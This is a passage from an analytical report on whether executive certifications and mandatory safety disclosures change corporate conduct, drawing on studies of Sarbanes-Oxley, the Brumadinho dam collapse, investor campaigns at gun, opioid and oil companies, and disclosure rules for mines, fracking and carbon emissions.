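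This explanation fits the order well. More than 95% of the companies certified on time, by Bhattacharya and his co-authors' count. Those that didn't were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. Investors learned little from the signatures because almost every company gave one, and they already knew about the problems at the companies that couldn't.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) did find a reaction. In *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, they report that companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares also narrowed in a way that suggests outsiders felt less at a disadvantage to insiders. Returns were higher at companies that were under investigation, recognised revenue aggressively, or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor. Investors had good reason to doubt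 these companies' accounts, so they could learn more from a sworn statement.

A signature might also matter at banks, since outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 banking groups subject to the order, all of which certified. On the day each bank certified, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and the others rose that day too, presumably because investors now expected them to certify as well. When Hirtle added each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day, the average gain was 0.85% to 1%.

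About half or more of that gain came from a single day's trading, so any other good news for big banks on 31 July would have looked like an effect of certification. Hirtle checked for this by looking at the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gain. The smaller banks that the order covered did gain, which makes coincidence less likely. Gains were also larger at banks that were harder for outsiders to assess, such as those with riskier loans or those that credit agencies rated differently. The study is reasonably good evidence that a signature helps when readers cannot easily judge a disclosure themselves.

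*Taking the Oath*, a paper by Griffin and David Lont that Griffin sent to the SEC (Griffin 2003), instead measured how far prices moved, regardless of direction. Prices moved more than usual when the SEC issued the order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies filed their first certifications. Griffin and Lont criticised Bhattacharya and his colleagues for comparing companies that certified on time with companies that mostly certified later, and for not allowing for the earnings announcements that some companies made around the same dates. They also pointed out that Bhattacharya's team had measured "normal" price movements over a period that included the certification itself, which would make a real reaction harder to detect.

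These are fair criticisms, but a larger price movement doesn't show that investors trusted the accounts more. Griffin himself told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. He warned that companies might have to pay more for capital if the uncertainty lasted.

The studies therefore disagree partly because they measured different things in different companies. Griffin and Lont could detect a reaction even where good and bad news cancelled out, while an average over several hundred companies could hide a gain among banks or suspect firms. But Chang and colleagues and Bhattacharya's team do contradict each other about the average company. They studied the same order and deadline but disagreed about whether prices rose at all, so the average rise was probably small.

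Who signs may also matter. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification*, argue that investors judge a certification partly by the chief executive's background. If so, a signature will reassure investors most when they already trust the signer, who may not be the person with the most accurate information.

### Whether the accounts became more honest

Share prices reflect what investors believed, and investors could have been wrong. HealthSouth, whose accounts were fraudulent, filed its certification with the SEC as other companies did. If signing had made executives check their figures thoroughly, many might have found errors. But Griffin and Lont note that the first certifications did not lead to a wave of corrected accounts, so either most of the figures were already right or most executives didn't check them carefully.

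Some evidence suggests that accounts later improved. In accrual-based earnings management, managers flatter profits through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that this practice increased steadily from 1987 until the Act passed and then fell significantly. But as it fell, managers did more real earnings management, which means changing the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Managers seem to have switched from one method to the other.

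Researchers still dispute these trends, which Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) re-examined in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* Even if Cohen and colleagues are right, the signatures may not have caused the change. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had frightened the people involved. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the signatures.

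The finding still matters for safety, because a manager could do something similar with a dam. If the chief executive has to sign a statement of when each dam was last inspected, the company may inspect more often but less carefully, or pay for the extra inspections with money meant for repairs, even though every date in the statement would be true.

The best parallel to the mining letter is a certification that the law doesn't require. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to include one were less likely to inflate their earnings. Honest executives have less to fear from signing, so this doesn't show that signing made anyone more honest. That matters a good deal to someone who hopes that asking for signatures will make companies more honest, but it may not matter much to an investor deciding which company to believe,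 because the signature is useful if it comes mostly from honest companies.

Strict rules may even make boards less demanding when something goes wrong. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies fully covered by Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies just small enough to be exempt from a key provision. The exempt companies became more likely to replace their chief executive after correcting their accounts, while the fully covered ones became less likely to. The researchers call this a "certification effect" because being covered by the law seems to reassure investors, so companies have less need to do so with a visible dismissal. They found no such difference for chief financial officers, who are more directly connected to the accounts but whose departure attracts less notice. Executives of small companies had to sign their accounts too, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of signatures.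 But a signature could have a similar drawback if investors take it as proof that a company is well run and ask fewer questions after an error.

### The dam that engineers had declared stable

The dam at Brumadinho collapsed only months after engineers signed declarations that it was stable. The engineers worked for the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, and signed the declarations in June and September 2018. Vale had hired and paid TÜV SÜD for the work.

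The engineers knew that the dam had little margin. They had calculated its factor of safety, which compares a dam's strength with the forces acting on it, as 1.09 when water pressure builds up faster than it can drain away. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail, and a panel of experts convened by Vale had recommended at least 1.3. After the collapse, one of the engineers told Brazilian police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign the declaration or not. He said he took this as a threat to the firm's contract.

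Few chief executives ever face as much personal liability as these signers did. Brazilian police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers within days of the collapse, and in 2020 prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide. The risk of arrest and prosecution didn't stop the engineers from signing. At the time, they were in immediate danger of losing the contract, while a collapse must have seemed unlikely.

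In April 2022 the SEC sued Vale, alleging that from 2016 the company had manipulated several dam safety audits, obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates and regularly misled investors, local governments and communities about the dam. The SEC's complaint also alleged that Vale had removed auditors who threatened its ability to obtain the certificates. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reported that Vale denied the allegations and said it would defend itself vigorously.

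Eleven months later, Vale settled by agreeing to pay a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its claims that Vale had committed fraud intentionally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The allegations therefore remain unproven. The payment was less than 1.4% of the more than $4 billion in market value that the SEC said Vale lost because of the collapse. The SEC did not charge any executives, so Vale's shareholders bore the cost.

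Vale's shares also traded in New York, so its chief executive already had to certify its annual report under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the reassurances that the SEC emphasised were in Vale's sustainability reports, which the Act doesn't require anyone to certify. In those reports, Vale told investors that all of its dams had stability certificates. A chief executive's signature on them probably wouldn't have helped, because the executive could have cited the certificates as evidence, as Vale did after the collapse.

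### Whether liability makes executives say less

Executives may respond to personal liability by disclosing less. A lawyer whose client has to sign a safety disclosure will probably try to replace "this dam meets the recommended factor of safety" with "we manage our dams responsibly". Courts would probably dismiss the second statement as puffery, so signing it carries less legal risk, but investors learn nothing from it. If the request is voluntary, the lawyer can also advise the client not to reply. Investors who insist on a signature may therefore get fewer replies, especially from the companies with the most to hide.

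This serious objection applies most to open-ended requests. When investors ask a company to describe its approach to safety, an executive can leave out the worst facts without anyone noticing. That is harder when they ask for the date of a dam's last outside review, because readers can see at once if the reply contains no date. "We don't know" is also a useful answer, and an executive can sign it without risk.

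The statement above the signature needs equally precise wording. In 2002 the SEC dictated the wording, so it could see which companies had departed from the rules. According to Griffin and Lont, 631 companies met the August deadline, but by the end of the next day only 334 certifications fully complied, and the rest needed more analysis or information. Investors can't compel companies to use their wording, but if they supply it, they can publish a list of the companies that changed it.

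The Brumadinho case shows how much the choice of question matters. If investors had asked Vale whether the dam had a certificate of stability, it could truthfully have said yes. The mining letter asked whether a dam had ever failed to get one, which is much better because a company that had replaced a reluctant auditor would have to disclose that or lie. Investors could also ask for the factor of safety itself. An executive would find that hard to answer vaguely, and an outside engineer could interpret a figure such as 1.09.

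### When a signature adds information

Investors can learn from an executive's signature only if executives are less willing to sign false statements than true ones. Suppose 80 of 100 companies have safe dams, and each must decide whether to sign a statement that its dams are safe. If every company signs, investors learn nothing, because 80% of the signers are safe, which investors already expected. But if 90% of the safe companies and only 30% of the unsafe ones sign, 72 of the 78 signers are safe (92%), compared with 8 of the 22 companies that refuse (36%). These numbers are invented, but they show that investors may learn more from refusals than from signatures. Investors should therefore publish the names of the companies that refuse.

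Executives at unsafe companies will avoid signing false disclosures only if they think someone could catch the lie before the dam fails. Investors should therefore ask for facts an outsider can check, such as the name of a reviewer they can contact. People lower down also need protection. An engineer who depends on the company for the next contract will find it hard to refuse to sign, and the chief executive's signature can't correct a false report that came from below. A regulator or insurer could choose and pay the reviewer instead. If the company still does this itself, investors can at least ask whether it has replaced a reviewer recently and why.

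The chair of a company that runs a dam might sign this statement: "I have read the last three outside reviews of this dam. No reviewer has declined to certify it since 2015, and the attached list contains every recommendation we have not carried out." The chair would have to read the reviews before signing, and any of the reviewers could contradict the statement.

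## What did investor campaigns achieve in guns, opioids and offshore drilling?

In February 2019 the chairman and the chief executive of Sturm Ruger, one of the largest American gun makers, signed a letter introducing the company's report on gun safety. In the letter, which the company filed with the SEC, they wrote that a shareholder vote had "obligated" it to produce the report (Sturm Ruger, 2019). The investors behind the vote got a signed public response but no safer gun. It is harder to tell what investor campaigns achieved at opioid companies and offshore drillers, because courts and regulators were acting at the same time.

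### Two gun makers that lost the vote

In 2018, Catholic investors filed the same proposal at Ruger and at American Outdoor Brands, which then owned Smith & Wesson. They asked each board to report by 8 February 2019 on evidence that the company monitored violent events involving its products, on its efforts to research and make safer guns, and on the financial and reputational risks it faced from gun violence. The boards could leave out proprietary information. IPJC's *Gun Safety* (2018) contains the text of the proposal.

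An investor could file a proposal with about $2,000 worth of shares, according to the gun blog The Truth About Guns. Ruger was worth just over $1 billion, so a filer might own only 0.0002% of it. American Outdoor complained that the filers had bought shares only to become activists. Both companies rebuffed the filers' attempts to talk, according to Fortune (2018), and the filers turned for support to BlackRock, the largest shareholder in each company.

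At Sturm Ruger's meeting in May 2018, shareholders backed the proposal with 69% of the vote, 7.19 million to 3.26 million, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2018). American Outdoor Brands' shareholders passed their version in September with 52%. In its *Shareholder Requested Report on Product Safety Measures and Monitoring of Industry Trends* (2019), the company instead reported that only 28% of its outstanding shares had supported the proposal. That figure is accurate, but only 26% of outstanding shares opposed it, and nearly a third belonged to people who had given their brokers no voting instructions.

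Christopher Killoy, Ruger's chief executive, told the meeting that the vote required only a report and could not force the company to change its business, which he called lawful and constitutionally protected. When a pastor who owned shares asked for a meeting within 30 days, Killoy refused. He said that Ruger didn't meet individual shareholders, even BlackRock or Vanguard, and that doing so might break the SEC's rule against telling some investors more than others. The pastor offered to send people who owned no shares. The SEC's rule allows meetings at which a company reveals no important new information, and many companies hold them.

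In its detailed report, American Outdoor described its safety catches one by one and disclosed that its contracts prohibit distributors from selling its guns at gun shows, which an outsider could check. To answer the request about monitoring, it hired a firm to search a year of news and social media. Smith & Wesson's brands appeared in less than 1% of the mentions of guns and crime, but about a quarter of the brand's own mentions in print and broadcast news concerned violent crime. The search measured publicity, and the company admitted that this method could not provide accurate data on actual violence. The company promised to continue the monitoring for at least another year.

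Investors could have asked American Outdoor two questions that were harder to deflect, namely how many traced guns it knew of and which distributors had handled them. When American police trace a gun used in a crime, the federal firearms bureau follows it from the manufacturer to the distributor and then to the shop. American Outdoor sold through only 13 distributors, four large retailers and three buying groups, so the list would have been short.

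The company refused to develop "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire, and some of its reasons were good. Fingerprint readers can fail on wet or dirty hands, batteries can go flat, and someone facing an attacker may not have time to try again. No American police force had adopted such a gun. The smart gun the company cited cost $1,800 and fired small-calibre ammunition, while a standard 9mm Smith & Wesson cost $389.

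The evidence on demand was weaker on both sides. In *American Outdoor Brands (AOBC) Disclosures to Investors*, the campaigners cited a survey in which 43% of gun owners were willing to buy a child-proof gun. The company criticised the methods of a different survey, cited by the proposal's filers, and noted that a gun-control group had funded it. But the company relied on a poll commissioned by the gun industry's trade association, in which 74% of people said they would not buy a smart gun or were not very likely to.

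American Outdoor's best argument came from its own history. In 2000, while American cities were suing gun makers, Smith & Wesson's previous managers agreed with the Clinton administration to add safety features and spend 2% of revenue on smart-gun technology. Gun owners boycotted the company. By its own account, sales fell 40% almost immediately, and its owner later sold it for just $45 million. No major rival had made the same promise, so angry customers could buy elsewhere. This helps explain why American Outdoor's managers feared their customers more than a group of nuns, though it doesn't prove that every safety improvement would drive customers away.

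The company also said it had seen no link between well-publicised shootings with its guns and any lasting fall in its revenue, profits or share price. If that is right, the campaigners' warning about financial risk was weak, because almost all the harm fell on people outside the company. A gun company's managers would then have no reason to care about that harm, though a universal owner still would.

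Neither company is known to have changed its guns because of the vote. American Outdoor said it was diluting the risk of its gun business by selling more outdoor goods, which had grown from nothing to 26% of revenue in four years. Nine months later, it announced that it would separate the two businesses (Miller, 2019, *American Outdoor Will Split From Gunmaker Smith & Wesson*). Shareholders could keep shares in both companies, but the gun maker would again depend on guns.

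Ruger's report disappointed the investors too. They complained that the company had called better tracking of its guns infeasible and dismissed smart guns as not worth pursuing, SGB Media reported. In its *Form 8-K* (2019), Sturm Ruger filed the report and said it was not admitting that any of the report was material and had no duty to update it.

The investors then tried to punish the directors. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises funds on how to vote, recommended opposing three of them, according to ICCR's *Majority Action and Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility Respond to Firearm Manufacturer*. But Ruger's board seats go to the candidates with the most votes, and in 2018 there were nine candidates for nine seats, so each needed only one vote. A later proposal about the risks of Ruger's marketing won 26.52% of the vote, according to PRI's *Material Marketing Risks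 at STURM, RUGER & COMPANY, INC*.

### Opioid companies changed their boards

The members of Investors for Opioid Accountability managed far more money. The coalition began in July 2017 with 30 members managing $1.3 trillion, and two years later it had 57 members managing $4 trillion, according to its *Two-Year Progress Report* (2019). Its leaders were Mercy Investment Services, which invests for an order of nuns, and a trust that pays for retired car workers' health care. As with the mining coalition, that total is a poor measure of how much of any one company the members owned.

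The coalition wrote to the boards of opioid manufacturers and distributors, and later to pharmacy chains. In its main proposal, it asked independent directors to report on how the board was managing the legal, financial and reputational risks of selling opioids. Investors wanted these reports to include projected opioid sales and spending to prevent the drugs from being diverted to illegal use. But most of their requests concerned oversight, such as which committee was responsible and how information reached it.

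In other proposals, investors asked companies to appoint an independent chair, disclose their lobbying, stop excluding legal costs from the profit figures used to set bonuses, and adopt clawback policies, which let the board take back an executive's pay after misconduct.

By July 2019 the coalition had filed 52 proposals and settled 26 of them before a vote. It counted these settlements as successes, along with the risk reports that 12 companies had issued or promised and the clawback policies that ten had adopted. When it closed in 2023, the totals were 14 risk reports and 17 clawback policies, according to Investors for Opioid and Pharmaceutical Accountability's *Five years of change-making* (2024). That is an impressive record for a campaign whose proposals were advisory, but some of the clawback policies may have little to do with the opioid crisis, because the coalition had widened its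 scope and its final list of companies includes Moderna and Biogen, which don't sell opioids.

The request for risk reports won 63% of the vote at Depomed, 57% at Rite Aid and 61% at Walgreens, according to Proxy Preview's *Majority Support For Disclosure Of Opioid Financial Risk*. At AmerisourceBergen, one of three distributors that controlled over 85% of the market, it won 41% of all votes. ICCR (2018) put support among independent shareholders there at 62%. Both figures can be right if insiders and affiliated companies cast about a third of the votes, all of them against. Walgreens alone owned about a quarter of AmerisourceBergen. The coalition's members later filed the same proposal at Walgreens.

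Both companies asked the SEC to let them leave the proposal off the ballot, and the SEC refused. In court, the distributors made an argument much like the gun makers'. They said they had delivered legal medicines that doctors had prescribed and licensed pharmacies had ordered. That is a fair defence of ordinary deliveries, but federal law also required distributors to report suspicious orders. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had already fined Cardinal Health and McKesson for failing to report suspicious activity. In West Virginia, manufacturers and distributors reportedly sold more than 780 million pills in six years, or over 400 for every resident.

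There is little sign that the investors changed how companies distributed the drugs. The Catholic magazine America (2019) reported that the coalition had won agreements "to better track distribution". Better tracking would be a real change in conduct, but the coalition's final list of achievements includes no such change and gives no figures for orders stopped or pharmacies cut off.

Government enforcement had started earlier and gone further. In January 2017, six months before the coalition formed, McKesson agreed to pay $150 million and accept an independent monitor. Then more than 2,000 counties, cities and health plans sued companies in the opioid industry. Under a settlement that became final in 2022, the three big distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also had to send their data to a shared clearinghouse and stop supplying pharmacies that showed signs of diversion.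 Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids.

The most useful disclosure also came from the courts. In 2019 newspapers won the release of DEA data that tracked 76 billion pills from manufacturers to individual pharmacies. The coalition quoted the total in its report. It could have asked distributors to publish similar data for later years, such as how many suspicious orders they had stopped in each county.

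Opioid sales and deaths don't show how much the coalition achieved. American doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids since 2012, so a further fall after 2017 would partly continue that trend. Overdose deaths involving opioids rose from 47,600 in 2017 to nearly 80,000 (ICCR's figure) in 2022. But illegally made fentanyl caused most of the increase, and no pharmaceutical company's board could have prevented that.

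The executive pay reforms are the best evidence that the coalition changed incentives. According to SHARE (2023), Johnson & Johnson's board left $5 billion of opioid charges out of a profit measure, which raised its chief executives' payouts by more than $2 million over 2019 and 2020. The coalition persuaded five companies to change how they treated large settlements, and three companies cut part of their chief executive's pay after campaigns against it. Executives who expect a settlement to reduce their pay have a reason to avoid one. It is unknown whether these policies led anyone to turn down a profitable but dangerous order.

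Because the coalition concentrated on boards, its successes are mostly evidence of better governance on paper. Its members might reply that they chose this focus because the lawsuits were already dealing with past sales. That was a sensible division of labour, and better oversight could prevent a future scandal.

### Oil companies faced new rules before they had to reply

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. In August, 58 investors with more than $2.5 trillion wrote to the chief executives of 27 oil and gas companies, according to Insurance Journal (2010). Chief Investment Officer's *State Pensions Tell Oil Companies to Responsibly Prepare for the Worst* noted that they did not write to BP. Here too, the $2.5 trillion total doesn't show what share of each company the investors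 held.

The investors asked about spending on spill prevention, plans for a deepwater blowout, the choice and supervision of contractors, and what the companies had learned from BP's accident. They asked for replies by 1 November, according to Environmental Protection's *Investors Ask Companies with Deep Water Wells for SPCC Plans* (2010). Claims Journal's *Investors Seek Oil Firms’ Safety Plans, Insurers’ Underwriting Plans* (2010) reported that most of the same investors also wrote to 26 insurers, asking whether they were considering changes to their exposure to offshore drilling. Writing to the insurers was clever because they can make a risky well more expensive, which most shareholders cannot do.

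Some of the questions required a figure, but others let companies answer in general terms. Asking about spill plans was also less useful than it sounds. At a congressional hearing that June, lawmakers showed that the big companies' plans for the Gulf were almost identical to BP's, and that several included measures to protect walruses, which don't live there. The other companies' executives argued that BP had drilled its well badly and that they would have drilled it differently, but a written plan couldn't show whether they were right. Investors would have learned more by asking for the date and result of the latest test of each rig's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency.

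Ceres, the investor network that coordinated the campaign, does not seem to have published how many of the 27 companies replied or what they said. This is a serious weakness in a campaign for disclosure, because the letters cannot be properly evaluated without that information. The nearest evidence on the quality of disclosure comes from annual filings. *Improving Management of Deepwater Oil Drilling Risks*, which discusses a Ceres study of ten large companies' filings for 2010, described disclosure as "a start but not sufficient" and called for fuller reporting on how companies managed the risk. The replies may have been better than the filings, but according to Oil Change International, the investors went on asking boards to improve both safety and disclosure, which suggests that the first answers had not satisfied them.

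Oil companies did change their conduct, but they had started before the investors' letters arrived. Two weeks before the letters, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had announced plans to spend $1 billion on equipment to contain a deepwater blowout. The US government had suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf in May, and in June it told operators' chief executives to certify that their companies were following the offshore safety rules. By the investors' deadline, it had also issued stricter rules on well design and safety management.

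The government lifted the suspension in October, but companies still had to show that they could contain a blowout to get a permit. It didn't approve the first new deepwater well of the kind it had suspended until the end of February 2011. Companies had more reason to satisfy the regulator, which could stop them from drilling, than the investors, who could cause some bad publicity. The letters may have helped someone inside a company argue for a larger safety budget, but there is no evidence that they did, and the new rules are enough to explain most of the change.

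### Why companies agreed to some requests and refused others

Companies were most willing to agree to the changes that burdened them least. A report is cheap to write, and a clawback policy takes money from executives only if they misbehave and the board decides to use it. Opioid companies were more reluctant to take power from their chief executives. Three agreed with the coalition to appoint a separate chair, while at eight others the proposal won high support but led to no agreement. The gun makers refused to redesign their products, which was the most expensive change. This pattern is fairly consistent, though the investors may have pushed harder for some reforms than for others.

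The precision of the request probably affected what companies published, but these campaigns provide little evidence on whether it affects conduct. In none of them did investors ask questions as precise as those in the tailings letter about each dam. They came closest in the gun proposal, which included a request for evidence of monitoring, and American Outdoor met that request by counting news stories. A more precise question would have ruled out that response, but the company could still have answered truthfully and sold the same guns.

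The threat of lawsuits explains more. Smith & Wesson promised new safety features in 2000, when cities were suing gun makers. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. In 2019, after losing a shareholder vote, Smith & Wesson rejected smart guns. The comparison isn't perfect, because the company had changed owners and had learned how its customers would react. Still, the lawsuits led it to promise a product redesign, while the vote produced only a document. Opioid distributors, which had no similar protection from lawsuits, accepted detailed controls on their shipments as part of a legal settlement.

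Lawsuits also change whether safety is profitable. BP expected its spill to cost $41 billion, and other drillers could see that a similar accident might ruin them. Andrew Logan of Ceres compared each deepwater well to "betting the company". Shareholders therefore had a strong reason to want safer wells even if they didn't care about the Gulf. Gun makers, by contrast, expected to lose more from safety features than from shootings. Many gun retailers, however, also sell other things to people who dislike guns. At Ruger's 2018 meeting, Colleen Scanlon of Catholic Health Initiatives, one of the investors behind the proposal, said that national retailers were restricting gun sales and removing assault-style weapons from their shelves in response to public pressure.

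Where safety costs a company money, investors have mostly obtained documents, and someone with more power has had to force changes in conduct. A request can still help if the answer gives a regulator, insurer or plaintiff something to act on. An opioid distributor's count of suspicious orders from each pharmacy would have done that, while a description of which board committee oversees opioids is much less useful to them.

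## Do companies become safer when they must publish safety records?

Companies tend to become somewhat safer when the law requires them to publish their safety records. In the best studies, the harm fell by around a tenth. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from any investor campaign, because researchers could compare companies that had to publish with similar companies that didn't. However, the law required these disclosures, whereas investors can only request them, and the harms were common ones, such as workplace injuries and wastewater spills.

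### How the comparison works

The studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change at the companies a rule covers and subtracts the change at similar companies it doesn't cover. Suppose listed mining companies had 20 injuries per 1,000 workers before a rule and 15 after it, while unlisted companies, which the rule left out, went from 16 to 14:

(15 − 20) − (14 − 16) = −3

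Injuries fell by five per 1,000 workers at the listed companies and by two at the unlisted companies, which improved without the rule, so only three of the five can be attributed to the rule. The listed companies would otherwise have had 18 injuries per 1,000 workers, so the rule reduced their injuries by about 17% (3 ÷ 18).

The two groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether injuries changed by similar amounts in both groups before the rule. If injuries at the listed companies were already falling faster, the estimate probably overstates the rule's effect.

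Researchers also need figures from before disclosure began, and often there are none. A 1986 law requires American factories to publish their toxic emissions. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) points out that researchers lack emissions data from before the law, so they still argue about whether publication reduced pollution.

### Mine owners who had to tell their shareholders

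In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That summer Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which mostly reformed banking but included a section on mine safety added by one of West Virginia's senators. The section requires companies that own American mines and file reports with the SEC to include serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which requires miners to leave the affected area, an American company must also report it in a separate filing within four business days. These rules have no materiality threshold, so a huge company must include even a mine too small to matter to its investors.

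The federal mine safety agency had already been publishing all of this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But it was often hard to tell who owned a mine. The Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming, for example, belonged to the Bridger Coal Company, which belonged mostly to the utility PacifiCorp, which belonged to an energy company that belonged to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate. After the rule took effect, the mine's violations appeared in Berkshire Hathaway's annual report.

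*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses records from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines belonging to the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners didn't file with the SEC. The comparison of safety violations covers 2,726 mines under the rule and 23,533 outside it. The comparison of injuries leaves out very small mines, which reduces the groups to 2,168 and 8,321.

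After the rule, citations (inspectors' formal findings of violations) per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the comparison mines. Injuries fell by 13%, or by 12% to 16% in other versions of the calculation. The researchers counted only injuries that killed a worker, caused permanent disability or kept someone off work for at least a week. Their estimates imply roughly one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

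Citations for minor violations fell along with those for serious ones, which makes it less likely that inspectors were just going easier on mines whose violations would be disclosed to shareholders. Lenient inspectors would probably have recorded serious violations as minor ones, which companies don't have to disclose. Companies might also hide injuries, but a week's absence from work is hard to hide, and the penalty for false reporting can include prison.

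A more serious worry is that the explosion itself frightened listed companies more than unlisted ones. Christensen and colleagues checked this against the January 2006 disaster at the Sago mine, also in West Virginia, which led Congress to tighten the safety rules for all mines. Listed and unlisted companies responded in much the same way, and they also followed similar trends in the other years before 2010. One earlier disaster can't prove that they would have reacted alike to the next one, but the similar response makes the rule a more likely explanation than fear.

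As safety improved, coal mines under the rule produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked than they would have otherwise, which the researchers estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (Their abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but the calculation in the text shows that it is the rise in labour costs.) The fall in productivity is good evidence that companies changed their conduct, because a company that had only improved its paperwork would have dug as much coal per hour as before. Owners also became somewhat more likely to close their most injury-prone mines.

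The 2017 journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, also reports fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

### Why old information had a new effect

The mine rule is unusual because it changed only where people could read the information. Christensen and colleagues therefore measured how share prices moved when a mine received an imminent danger order. Before 2010, when the order appeared only on the agency's website, the owner's shares didn't react over the next five trading days. Once companies also had to file a report with the SEC, the shares fell by an average of 0.7%, after adjusting for market movements. A company's first such report brought the largest drop, about 2% over two days, compared with 0.6% for later ones. Investors seem to have learned something from the filings, even though the same information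 was already free on the agency's website.

The evidence on share prices is weaker than the evidence on injuries, since most of the price differences are only just distinguishable from chance. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more when an order appeared in a filing. Funds that promise to invest responsibly reacted most strongly, but they owned only about 0.3% of the average company, so their sales can't explain much of the fall in price.

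It is also unclear whether managers improved safety because of the share price. Three-quarters of the companies (114 of the 151) never reported an imminent danger order between 2010 and 2014. Their managers may have wanted to avoid having to report one, or may have had a different reason to act. Chief executives already had to certify their companies' periodic reports, so the new rule in effect made them sign off on the safety record every quarter. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this could have drawn top managers' attention to safety. If they are right, this is the best available support for the signatures that the tailings investors asked for in 2019. But every company under the rule was subject to both the publicity and the signature, so the study can't separate their effects.

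### Fracking wells and the rivers near them

Bonetti and colleagues studied fracking disclosures, whose most important readers were probably people who lived near the wells. Fracking releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. The wells then bring up large amounts of very salty wastewater, which pollutes rivers if the operator spills or dumps it. Between 2010 and 2015, American states began to require operators to publish the location of each new well, the operator's name and the chemicals in the fluid.

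The researchers combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water quality measurements from 2006 to 2019. They compared watersheds (areas that drain to a common outlet) that had fracking wells with nearby ones that had none. After the rules took effect, concentrations of four salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 14% relative to comparison watersheds across the same state, and by 9% relative to closer neighbours. The fall in bromide, one of the four salts, was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed it alone.

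Unlike most research on disclosure, this study used measurements that didn't come from the companies, so operators couldn't make a river look cleaner by reporting selectively. The timing is also consistent with an effect from the rules. Salt levels usually spike three to six months after drilling starts, when most of the wastewater comes up, and that spike was 22% smaller after the rules. In the four states with spill data, spills and similar incidents became about 5% to 6% less likely. Watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover, showed no significant change.

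Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from running each well more cleanly. They didn't have to disclose this improvement, since the forms list the chemicals that go into a well, not the contents of the wastewater that comes out. Operators also reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but rivers didn't improve more where the chemicals had changed most. A company that cared only about how its forms looked could have switched chemicals and kept spilling. These operators seem to have worried about how their neighbours would react to any bad news, including news that wasn't on the form.

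### Carbon reporting and its loopholes

In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of the information was already public, because an EU register listed the emissions of individual power stations and factories. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues matched ten years of those emissions to the companies that owned the sites in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021). Companies under the British rule reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies in other European countries. Their gross margins (what remains of sales after the direct costs of production) didn't change significantly.

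The 8% estimate is less certain than it looks. *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, an earlier draft from the same project, estimated about 18%, and a second draft estimated 14% to 18%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, by Jouvenot and Krueger, used different data and put the effect of the British rule at about 16%. All of these estimates point in the same direction, but the project's figure fell by about half between drafts, so its size depends heavily on the method.

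A company can also reduce its own emissions by outsourcing polluting work. Tan, Luo and Su compared mandates across countries and found that emissions in companies' supply chains fell too. That is mildly reassuring, though companies usually have to estimate their suppliers' emissions.

Results in the United States were less encouraging. From 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, and it published the results. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that power plants above the threshold reduced their emission rates by 7%. But emissions rose by at least 25% at some small plants that didn't have to report, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). Yang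 and colleagues detected strategic behaviour by some companies. Moving production from plants that report to plants that don't would produce this pattern.

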